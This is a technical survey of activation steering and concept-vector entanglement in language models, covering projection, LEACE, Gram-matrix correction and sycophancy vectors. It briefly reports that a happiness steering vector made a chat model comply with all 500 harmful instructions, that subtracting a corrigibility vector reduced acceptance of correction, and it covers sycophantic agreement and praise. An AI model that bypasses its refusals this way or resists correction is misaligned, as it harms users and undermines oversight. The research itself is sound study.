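# Separating entangled behavioural concepts in language models: sparse autoencoders, denoised concept vectors and linear subtraction

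## Concept vectors and how behaviours become entangled

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that roughly represents a property people can name, such as sycophancy, refusal, praise or the past tense. Researchers extract these vectors from example texts. Adding one to the model's activity while it writes tends to bring out the property, and subtracting it tends to suppress it. The technique takes little compute and needs no retraining, but a vector meant for one behaviour often changes others as well, which researchers call entanglement. To separate the behaviours, some researchers subtract the unwanted direction from the wanted one. Others train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then either steer with those directions or use them to remove noise from a concept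 vector. Whether the sparse methods are better justified than subtraction depends on what a concept vector is and why entanglement arises.

### Activations and linear directions

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, usually with more than a thousand coordinates. Each layer computes an update from the token and its context and adds it to the token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts h into probabilities for the next token.

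Single coordinates of h seldom mean anything by themselves. The working assumption behind concept vectors, the linear representation hypothesis, is that directions do:

h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is the direction for concept i, and zᵢ is how strongly the text expresses that concept. The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier systems learned for single words. In those embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

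Researchers disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which every concept has a linear direction, from a weak version, on which some concepts do. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Several models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any concept without a linear direction can be treated as an exception. Results also depend heavily on how the experimenter defines the concept. In a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues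 therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset whenever they claim that a representation is linear.

### Finding a direction, steering with it and reading it

The commonest recipe needs one set of texts with the concept and another without it. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, give the standard definition of the difference-in-means vector:

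v = (mean of h over the positive examples) − (mean of h over the negative examples)

Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, is the paired form. Each of n multiple-choice questions pᵢ appears twice, once with the answer letter that matches the behaviour (cᵢ⁺) and once with the letter that does not (cᵢ⁻), and the activations come from the position of that letter:

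v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − h(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

The formula is still a difference of two means, but the data improves the result. The two prompts differ in a single token, so the subtraction removes whatever the shared question contributes to both activations.

Steering then replaces h with h + αv as the model runs, where the number α sets the strength and direction of the change. In Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues tested a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. Adding it raised the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Steering had little effect on sycophancy. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Large values of α damage the text, so experimenters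 have to calibrate it. Hiramatsu and colleagues scale v to unit length and set α to a fixed multiple of the average length of the negative activations.

A linear probe does the opposite job. It detects a concept and leaves the model alone. In its usual form it is a logistic regression,

P(concept present) = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses the weights w and the offset b that best classify labelled examples. Both w and v are lists of the same length, and researchers often swap one for the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show why this is risky. Stretch one axis of the activation space tenfold, and the matching coordinate of v grows tenfold, while the coordinate of w must shrink tenfold to keep giving the same score. The vector v describes how activations move when a concept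 appears; w describes how to read the concept off. Identifying them requires an extra assumption about lengths and angles.

### Three meanings of entanglement

The word covers three conditions that can come apart.

Two concepts are geometrically entangled when their directions are not orthogonal, meaning the cosine of the angle between them is not zero. Braun (2025) uses this definition in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and infers that concepts can be changed independently only if their directions are orthogonal.

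Entanglement in detection means that the score for one concept responds to another. If activations are sums of concept directions aⱼ, each scaled by a strength zⱼ, then the probe bᵢ for concept i gives the score Σⱼ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ). Another concept j therefore affects this score in proportion to bᵢ·aⱼ, and has no effect when that product is zero. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives this formula and illustrates it with the concepts "cat" and "happy". As an example with invented numbers, let the direction for "cat" be (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" be (0.6, 0.8), so that they overlap heavily, with a cosine of 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) still scores 1 on "cat" and 0 on "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse, so each concept can be detected without interference from the other. A researcher who used the "cat" direction itself as the detector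 would get a false reading of 0.6 on every text where "happy" has strength 1.

The same numbers weaken Braun's inference. Adding the "cat" direction to an activation leaves the score of the "happy" probe unchanged, so if the later layers read happiness through that probe, steering towards cats has no effect on happiness. Control depends on the angle between the added direction and the directions that the rest of the model reads.

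Behavioural entanglement means that steering one concept also changes another in the output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) formally describes the absence of entanglement as causal selectivity, a definition it takes from earlier work by Park and colleagues. Under causal selectivity, adding the vector for one concept leaves the probability of the other unchanged.

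Real interventions fall well short of that. In an early example, from *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) presented LLaMA-2-Chat-13B with short scenarios meant to evoke six emotions and extracted a direction for each, using a method based on principal components rather than a difference of means. They then gave the model 500 harmful instructions. It complied with none of them when unsteered or steered with the sadness vector, but with all of them when steered with the happiness vector. The sadness result rules out the explanation that any strong push breaks the safety training. Zou and colleagues note that people also comply more readily in a good mood. Another possibility is that refusals have an apologetic tone, so steering towards cheerfulness also steers away from the way refusals begin. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

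The other early case is Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, which tested 29 features (single units of a sparse autoencoder) in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning up a feature that was active on discussions of gender bias, from the lowest to the highest setting that left general abilities intact, raised the model's gender-bias score on a standard test by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. The feature was not necessarily active on texts about age bias, so checking only which texts activated it would have missed this effect. An anti-abortion feature also shifted answers on immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the feature that was supposed to concern immigration. These figures are noisy because they rest on ten sampled answers per question, but they show that a direction from a sparse autoencoder can also entangle behaviours.

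*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) later measured the problem more systematically. It applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and scored each steered model on nine aspects of safety. Its entanglement score is the root mean square of the changes on every test except the target. All five methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviours such as sycophancy got worse by as much as 76%, and vectors meant to reduce hallucination moved political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. These are the extremes across many combinations of method and model, and typical shifts are smaller. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more typical result. With plain vector steering, the ratio of unintended to intended movement between two cultural dimensions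 was 0.72–0.81.

Behavioural entanglement can also persist after geometric entanglement is removed. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters with two traits each. One of them, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone produced little of either trait. Adding a difference-in-means vector for the rubber-duck style then made the model discourage friendships in up to 70% of its responses. To test whether overlapping directions caused this, Hahm and colleagues removed the style vector's entire component along the friendship vector and steered again.

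| Character: steered trait → trait that emerged | Original vector | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl: love of owls → love of acacia trees | up to 60% | up to 70% |
| Quanquer: interest in quantum mechanics → wish to conquer humanity | up to 90% | up to 80% |
| Ducky: rubber-duck style → discouraging friendships | up to 70% | up to 60% |

A model not trained on the documents showed no such effect. The percentages are the best results from a sweep over layers and strengths, so the differences between the columns mean little. The finding is that the effect persists. The most likely explanation is that later layers derive the second trait from the first. If so, editing the vector at a single layer will not reliably separate them.

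### Where entanglement comes from

Suppose for a moment that the linear hypothesis holds exactly. Averaging is a linear operation, so the difference-in-means vector must be

v = Σᵢ Δᵢaᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the average strength of concept i in the positive examples minus its average strength in the negative ones. A clean vector for one concept would have a single Δ that differs from zero. Three things spoil this.

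The simplest cause of entanglement is a confound, a concept that unintentionally differs between the two sets of examples. In the multiple-choice format, the answer letter can be a confound. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the answer is "A" or "B", whatever the behaviour. If the sycophantic answer were always "A", the vector for sycophancy would partly be a vector for the letter. Adding more examples of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the same mixed vector.

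Sampling noise does shrink with more data. A concept unrelated to the contrast will still turn up slightly more often in one finite set of texts than in the other. If its strength varies with standard deviation s, then with n examples on each side its Δ will typically be about s√(2/n). This is small for a single concept, but a model represents many. With 10,000 unrelated concepts that vary independently with s = 0.1, and 100 examples on each side, the combined noise has a length of about 1.4, which exceeds the contribution of a target concept whose Δ is 1. Using 1,000 examples on each side reduces the noise to about 0.45. Pairing also helps, because concepts that come from the shared question cancel within each pair.

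Entanglement is hardest to remove when the model's own representations of two concepts overlap. Some of this overlap comes from the concepts themselves. As Braun observes, toxic text usually has negative sentiment, and a vector for toxicity with no trace of sentiment might no longer be a vector for toxicity. Some comes from training, as with Ducky. Some also arises because a model needs far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so it can't give every concept a direction orthogonal to all the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how small networks represent concepts under this constraint. When each concept was active often, a network with two dimensions represented the two most important concepts in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. As the concepts became rarer, it represented four as two opposed pairs, and then five as the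 corners of a pentagon, where neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31. Representing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference between the concepts.

Superposition can cause little interference between concepts. If at most k concepts are active at once, each with a strength of at most 1, and no two directions have an inner product above ε/k, the total error in reading any one concept stays below ε. Garg and colleagues proved that about k² log m dimensions are enough to read m concepts linearly with this method, so the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition therefore makes some geometric overlap unavoidable but does not, by itself, account for effects as large as the one Zou and colleagues found.

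### What "more principled" means

Advocates of one method or another often call it principled. Three requirements give the word some content.

A principled method rests on explicit assumptions that an experiment could disprove. The claim that concepts are linear does not meet this standard, for the reasons Lee and colleagues give. They also insist that researchers specify whether they mean that a concept is present in the activations, which a probe can test, or that the model uses it, which only an intervention can test. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) come closer in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed set, and use this assumption to predict which features autoencoders of different sizes should share.

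How concepts are separated should also depend mainly on the data, with little left to the researcher's choices. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumption and with sufficiently varied combinations of concepts, the most economical decomposition is unique apart from the order of its parts. They also note that no method can use the data to tell two concepts apart if they always occur together. Subtraction also involves arbitrary choices. Whether two directions count as orthogonal depends on the inner product, and Yao and colleagues point out that using the standard one is an assumption beyond the linear hypothesis. Park and colleagues proposed a different inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues replied that random vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, so this orthogonality may reveal little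 about what the model has learned.

Lastly, the method should accurately predict what an intervention will do. A decomposition can be unique and have features that are easy to interpret, yet still lead to wrong predictions. The texts that activated Anthropic's gender-bias feature did not indicate that steering with it would also increase age bias, and the right angle between Ducky's two vectors wrongly suggested that the intervention would not harm friendships.

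## Subtracting or projecting out an unwanted direction

When a vector v for one behaviour also carries a second, unwanted behaviour, the cheapest repair is to take the unwanted part out with a little linear algebra. The researcher needs a vector u for the unwanted behaviour, usually another difference-in-means vector scaled to length 1. Scaled subtraction removes a chosen amount of it:

v′ = v − λu

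Projecting out removes the whole component of v along u:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

Projecting out is therefore scaled subtraction with λ = v·u, the only value that makes v′ orthogonal to u. Much of its appeal is that the researcher doesn't have to tune λ. The same operations are used in an experiment that projects other behaviours out of a sycophancy vector, and in methods that subtract noise identified with a sparse autoencoder. Those methods differ mainly in where u comes from.

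### A worked example

Let the wanted concept have the direction A = (1, 0) and the unwanted one B = (0.6, 0.8), the same pair that stood for "cat" and "happy" above. Suppose a confound in the examples adds some of B, so that the researcher measures

v = A + 0.5B = (1.3, 0.4).

The inner product v·B is 1.1, so projecting out B gives v − 1.1B = (0.64, −0.48). This vector is at right angles to B, but its cosine with A is only 0.8, compared with 0.96 for the original v. By this measure, the projection made things worse, because A itself overlaps with B. Of the 1.1 that the projection removed, only 0.5 was contamination and the other 0.6 belonged to A, which leaves A − 0.6B.

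Scaled subtraction with λ = 0.5 recovers A exactly, but this value can't be determined from v and B alone. The measured vector would be the same if the wanted direction were (1.3, 0.4) and there were no contamination. A researcher can try several values of λ, steer with each and measure both behaviours, but λ is then chosen by experiment rather than derived algebraically.

If the researcher knows A as well, the amounts follow from two equations. Write v = c₁A + c₂B and take the inner product of both sides with A and then with B:

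1.3 = c₁ + 0.6c₂
1.1 = 0.6c₁ + c₂

The solution is c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5. The coefficients on the right form the Gram matrix G, the table of inner products between the known directions. For any number of linearly independent directions, collected as the columns of a matrix D, the Gram matrix is G = DᵀD and the amounts are

c = G⁻¹Dᵀv.

Linear algebra is enough once a researcher knows both directions, but finding them is the hard part. A researcher who already knows A also has little further use for v.

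In practice, u is usually as impure as v. Suppose the contrast meant for B picked up some of A, giving u = B + 0.5A = (1.1, 0.8). Projecting this u out of v (after scaling u to length 1) leaves about 0.53A − 0.45B, whose cosine with A is 0.59. The result contains almost as much B as A, but with B's sign reversed. There may also be no single correct u. Braun extracted steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but steered about equally well overall. Projecting out one would leave part of the others in place.

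### Several directions at once

To remove several unwanted directions, collect them as the columns of a matrix U and project out the subspace they span:

v′ = (I − P)v, where P = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

The middle factor is again the inverse of a Gram matrix, and it corrects for overlap among the unwanted directions. Subtracting the projection onto each direction separately omits this correction and removes the shared part more than once. If both A and B are unwanted, for example, nothing of v should remain, because together they span the whole plane. Subtracting 1.3A and 1.1B instead leaves (−0.66, −0.48), which points roughly opposite to v.

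The Gram matrix also has a use when the researcher wants to steer several concepts at once. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, start from a list w of requested strengths, one for each direction. The obvious steering vector is the weighted sum Dw. Its inner product with direction j is the j-th entry of Gw, which mixes in every other request in proportion to the overlap. They replace the sum with

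DG⁻¹w,

whose inner product with direction j is exactly wⱼ. A direction with a requested strength of zero gets an inner product of zero.

This correction does not recover A. Requesting strength 1 on A and 0 on B gives (1, −0.75), which is the projected vector (0.64, −0.48) rescaled. Requesting 0 on A and 1 on B gives (0, 1.25). In effect, the method projects all the other directions out of each one and then adjusts the lengths. Each corrected vector is orthogonal to the other concept's original direction, but the cosine between the two corrected vectors is −0.6, compared with +0.6 between A and B.

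### Reading a concept and writing it

The vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) are the earlier probes that detect "cat" and "happy" without interference. The Gram correction therefore writes concepts using vectors suited to reading them. Whether that is right depends on how the later layers read B. The table shows how much each candidate changes the reading of B if those layers use the interference-free probe, and if they take the inner product with B.

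| Vector added | Change if later layers use the probe (0, 1.25) | Change if later layers use B itself |
|---|---|---|
| Measured vector v = (1.3, 0.4) | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| A = (1, 0) | 0 | +0.6 |
| v with B projected out = (0.64, −0.48) | −0.6 | 0 |

The clean vector is A in the middle column and the projected vector in the right column. Projecting out in the wrong case suppresses B.

In real models, too, the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best one for writing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions that runs from one to the other:

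w(γ) ∝ (C + γI)⁻¹v

Here v is the difference-in-means vector, I is the identity matrix and C is the covariance of the activations within each class (texts with the concept and texts without it). When γ is very large, w(γ) points along v. When γ is small, the inverse of C shrinks the directions along which texts vary for unrelated reasons, and w(γ) approaches the classical linear discriminant, which separates the two classes best. Multiplying the discriminant by the covariance of all the activations gives a multiple of v, so the discriminant and v point in the same direction only if v is an eigenvector of that covariance.

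Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering has larger effects on everything, so they compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best detector was closer to the discriminant end than the best steering vector was. The best detectors ranked a text with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for v. When used to steer truthfulness, those detectors moved the model's answers only 21–64% as far as v did.

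The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as v, and a direction between the two had a 27–56% stronger effect than v. Much of that gain came from using different texts for probing and steering. With matched texts, it disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third. The order of the two optima did not change with matched texts, and it also held at 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

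These results support steering with something close to the difference in means, and they are evidence against reusing a probe's weights as a steering vector. They do not show which column of the table applies to a given model. Only a steering test can show that, because a researcher fits the probe to labelled texts, and the model's later layers may read the concept along a different direction.

### LEACE: erasing a concept with the data's covariance

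The 0.5 that v and B could not reveal can come from the activations themselves. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give a closed-form method that edits every activation so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀC⁻¹δ].

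Here δ is the difference-in-means vector for the concept to erase, μ is the mean of all activations, and C is now their overall covariance (with a pseudoinverse where C has no inverse). The fraction is the score of a covariance-adjusted probe, which estimates how strongly h expresses the concept compared with the average text. LEACE subtracts that amount of δ. It therefore removes the concept along δ but measures it with a different vector, whereas an ordinary projection uses δ for both.

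In the worked example, if activations are aA + bB and the strengths a and b vary independently from text to text, then δ points along B. The covariance turns δ into a multiple of the probe (0, 1.25), and LEACE removes exactly the part of each activation that B contributed. Because the measured vector v is a difference, μ cancels, and applying LEACE to v returns A. The researcher needs labels for B and enough activations to estimate C, but does not need to know A.

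Belrose and colleagues prove that linear classifiers cannot detect a concept if and only if the average activation is the same with and without it. Failing to detect the concept means that no linear classifier does better, under any convex loss function, than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer. Many edits achieve this, including projecting the difference in means out of every activation. LEACE is the edit that changes the activations least in mean squared distance, and the same edit is optimal for every choice of inner product. This partly answers Yao and colleagues' objection that right angles depend on an arbitrary inner product, because the data determine the angle of LEACE's projection.

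The smaller edit matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. The model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24, worse than guessing words from their frequency alone. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. A researcher with only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

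The guarantee applies to the data used to fit the method, so it holds only approximately on new texts. It does not cover nonlinear readers, such as the layers of a transformer. It also covers only detection, not the effects of steering.

A more awkward problem arises when the wanted and unwanted concepts tend to occur together, as sycophancy and praise probably do. In the example, if β is the average difference in a between texts with and without B, LEACE now leaves (a − βb)A, up to a constant. This removes the part of the wanted signal that the presence of B predicted. Among texts with the same strength of A, the remainder still varies with b, so a classifier that compares only such texts can still detect B.

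He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if two yes-or-no labels are associated, no edit can hide the unwanted label from linear classifiers both across all examples and within each group defined by the wanted label, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the wanted label. Their experiments used image models, but the theorem is not specific to them. In chest X-rays, for example, a chest tube is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. After LEACE was used to erase the tube label, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis group recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE.

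An earlier result of Belrose and colleagues fits this account. They erased gender from the embeddings of short biographies, and a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. This gap compares men and women within the same profession, and erasing gender across the whole population does not control for differences within a profession.

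For behaviours, the researcher therefore has to decide what separation should mean, since the covariance does not determine this. Praise could be made undetectable overall, which loses some of the sycophancy signal, or undetectable among equally sycophantic texts, which leaves it predictable from sycophancy itself.

### Corrected vectors in steering experiments

Pan and colleagues tested the Gram correction on 1,255 climate questions from StackExchange. Their four concepts were values an answer might emphasise: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. They computed a vector for each value by taking the model's mean activation when it answered as a persona that held the value and subtracting its mean activation under a neutral prompt. The four vectors overlapped heavily, with cosines from 0.54 to 0.87 in Llama-3.2-3B. More than 70%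 of their variance lay along one shared direction, which Pan and colleagues interpret as a general shift towards opinionated writing.

They steered the model towards one value at a time on 200 questions. A second language model judged whether the steered or the unsteered answer emphasised each value more. The net steering effect is the steered answer's win rate on the target value minus its average win rate on the other three. A win rate of 50% means no change.

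| Vectors, with or without the Gram correction | Target value | Other values | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Difference in means, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| Principal component, uncorrected | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7 |
| Principal component, corrected | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8 |

The correction more than doubled the net effect of the difference-in-means vectors, a statistically significant change. Most of the improvement came from pushing the other values below their unsteered level. The uncorrected vectors had left those values almost unchanged, at 49.4%, despite having large cosines. The same happens in the worked example when later layers use an interference-free probe, where the corrected vector suppresses B even though adding A alone doesn't affect it. Causal selectivity requires steering to leave other concepts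 unchanged, so by that standard the correction made these vectors less selective.

There are two complications. First, an answer has limited room, so saying more about social justice may mean saying less about economics. Personas given in a prompt also slightly lowered the emphasis on other values on average. Second, in a smaller sweep of 20 questions, the uncorrected vectors did raise the other values, to win rates of 63–65%, and the correction lowered these rates at the highest strengths, as the theory predicts.

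The benefit of the correction varied in other settings. With eight and ten values, the uncorrected vectors had net effects of about −3.5 points, meaning that the other values rose more than the target, while the corrected vectors had net effects of +9.0 and +6.7. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gain for difference-in-means vectors was under 3 points. For requests that mixed several values, the gain was 4.5 points and not statistically significant. Instructing the model to emphasise the target value scored 16.9, slightly above the corrected vectors, and combining instruction with steering scored 27.7.

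Pan and colleagues also compared these vectors with probes trained to detect which values a question involves. In the 8B model, the cosines between the two were only 0.01–0.09, and they conclude that probe directions can be used to detect values but not to control them. Their evidence for this is weaker than Sadeghi and Becker's. The probes were trained on a contrast in the content of questions and the steering vectors on a contrast between personas, so some difference is unsurprising. In the 3B model, the probe directions also had a net effect of 5.8, almost the same as that of the uncorrected steering vectors.

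Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, used subspace projection to separate the factors behind jealousy. Psychologists attribute jealousy of a more successful person mainly to that person's superiority and to the field's relevance to one's self-image. Shou and Guan extracted a difference-in-means vector for each factor from up to 200 pairs of short scenarios, and added a vector for the day of the week as a placebo. They then projected the other two vectors out of each of the three vectors and steered eight models with the results. The purified superiority and relevance vectors moved the models' jealousy ratings in the intended directions, and the weekday vector had little effect.

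This shows that the purified vectors work, but Shou and Guan did not steer with the original vectors for comparison, so it doesn't show whether purifying them helped. Their regression doesn't show that either. They predicted each scenario's position along a jealousy vector from its scores on the three purified vectors, and the fit was close. But the purified vectors span the same subspace as the originals, so a regression on the original scores would have fitted exactly as well, and only the weights on the factors would have differed.

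A third use had a narrower target, the directions of individual words. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) built a vector that makes models explain things by analogy, from the difference between prompts that ask for an analogy and prompts that ask for a technical explanation. At the high strength of 2, Gemma-2-9B's answers degenerated into "imagine imagine imagine", with 37–40 occurrences of the word where normal answers had at most two. This happened because about 10% of the vector's length lay along the direction that the model's output layer uses for the token "Imagine". Xu projected out this direction and those of related words such as "like" and "similar", and the count fell to 3–6.

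The projection shortened the vector by only 1–5%, which Xu takes as a sign that the vector is mostly about meaning and hardly about particular words. Length is a poor measure of this, because removing a component whose cosine with the vector is c shortens the vector by only about c²/2. A 5% cut corresponds to a cosine of about 0.3, which is a sizeable overlap. The steering results are better evidence for Xu's reading, because the original and cleaned vectors performed about equally well at the ordinary strengths of 0.5 to 1. The projection therefore mainly helps to prevent collapse at high strength, and it does so only partly. Even with the cleaned vector, the quality of Gemma's answers peaked at strength 1 and fell sharply from 1.5. At strength 3 and above, the answers could still collapse into repetitions of "Okay" or "picture", which had not been on the list.

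## Separating behaviours by choosing better contrasts

A researcher can keep a confound out of a concept vector, rather than subtract it afterwards, by choosing the examples differently. A concept enters the difference-in-means vector only if its average strength differs between the two sets of examples. Suppose a model praises the user in 60% of its sycophantic answers and in 20% of its other answers. The sycophancy vector then contains 0.4 times the direction for praise. If the researcher writes praise into exactly half of the answers in each set, that contribution drops to zero, and the researcher doesn't need to know the direction for praise or how much of it to subtract.

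Statisticians call this a factorial design. Every combination of the properties appears in fixed proportions, so no property predicts another.

### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) applied this design to three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement means repeating the user's claim when it is false, and genuine agreement means repeating it when it is true. Sycophantic praise means flattering the user extravagantly, whether or not the user is right. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model calls the user brilliant and answers 5, the reply shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

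| | User's claim is true | User's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

Praise varies independently of the four cells. It comes in many wordings, alongside controls such as "perfectly adequate" that resemble a compliment only in form. The user is introduced as a mathematics professor at Caltech, so praise for a simple sum is bound to be excessive.

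Repeating a falsehood is sycophantic only if the model would otherwise answer correctly. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only questions for which the model, when asked neutrally, gave the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer and was right in at least 80% of 50 samples. They built nine datasets this way, one of arithmetic and eight of simple facts, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They used templates to write the replies, so that the datasets included kinds of reply that a well-behaved model would rarely produce. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector at the end of the reply, using every reply without the behaviour as a negative example.

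In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2–10, with a cosine of about 0.99. They then diverged, reaching a cosine of about 0.07 by layer 25, and partly realigned from layer 30. Detection of both kinds improved as the vectors diverged. AUROC, the probability that a vector scores a random example of the behaviour above a random other example (0.5 is chance), rose from 0.6–0.8 in layers 5–15 to above 0.97 in layers 20–30. Praise was detectable by layer 8, and its vector's cosine with both agreement vectors stayed below 0.2 throughout.

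Four other models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the vectors misclassified 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine, but only 42 of 20,000 disagreements as agreement. In the late layers they misclassified 749 of the sycophantic agreements.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the behaviours separately. For the two kinds of agreement, a simpler account also fits the cosines. Suppose the model represents only whether a reply agrees with the user, along a direction A, and whether the reply is true, along an orthogonal direction T. Apart from a shared constant, the average activations in the four cells are then A + T for genuine agreement, A for sycophantic agreement, T for correct disagreement and 0 for incorrect disagreement. Subtracting the mean of the other three cells gives

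sycophantic agreement: A − (A + 2T)/3 = ⅔(A − T)
genuine agreement: (A + T) − (A + T)/3 = ⅔(A + T)

and the cosine between the two vectors is

(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²).

This is near 1 in early layers, where the model barely represents whether the reply is true, and 0 once the two signals are equally strong. A fall from 0.99 to 0.07 means T grows from about 7% to about 93% of the length of A, which doesn't require a separate representation of sycophancy.

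If this account is right, the vector would still be useful. Subtracting A − T pushes the model towards both disagreement and truth. These effects reinforce each other when the user is wrong but oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement should mostly survive.

A vector for A alone lacks this protection. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, computed the plain difference between disagreeing and agreeing in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested each topic with two opposite opinions. When the prompt cast the model as a friend in casual conversation, steering with this vector cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, from a similar starting level. Under a neutral prompt, even half the steering strength reduced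 agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

Buchan also found that the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, but the steering vector projected about equally onto both. Some of the difference between the subspaces may come from topic, because six of the seven sycophantic topics were matters of taste. Vennemeyer and colleagues' grid uses the same questions in every cell.

### Steering with the separated vectors

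Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each vector to one layer at a time. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points. A layer counts as selective if the target behaviour changed by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour (counting changes under 1 point as 1 point).

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in target | Largest change in another | Selective layers |
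|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

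These figures are better evidence that praise is separate from agreement than that the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other. Before steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so adding the sycophancy vector could not raise genuine agreement, and subtracting the genuine-agreement vector could not lower sycophantic agreement. Buchan's general agreement vector might have looked just as selective on this test. Praise could have changed, but in the two Qwen models it hardly did when either kind of agreement was steered.

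As a further check, Vennemeyer and colleagues projected behaviours' directions out of the activations. Removing a behaviour's own directions reduced its detection to chance (AUROC 0.44–0.55), while removing another behaviour's directions made little difference in later layers. Steering also stayed selective after they projected the other two behaviours out of each steering vector. The steering result adds little to the evidence from the cosines, because projection barely changes vectors that are already nearly orthogonal.

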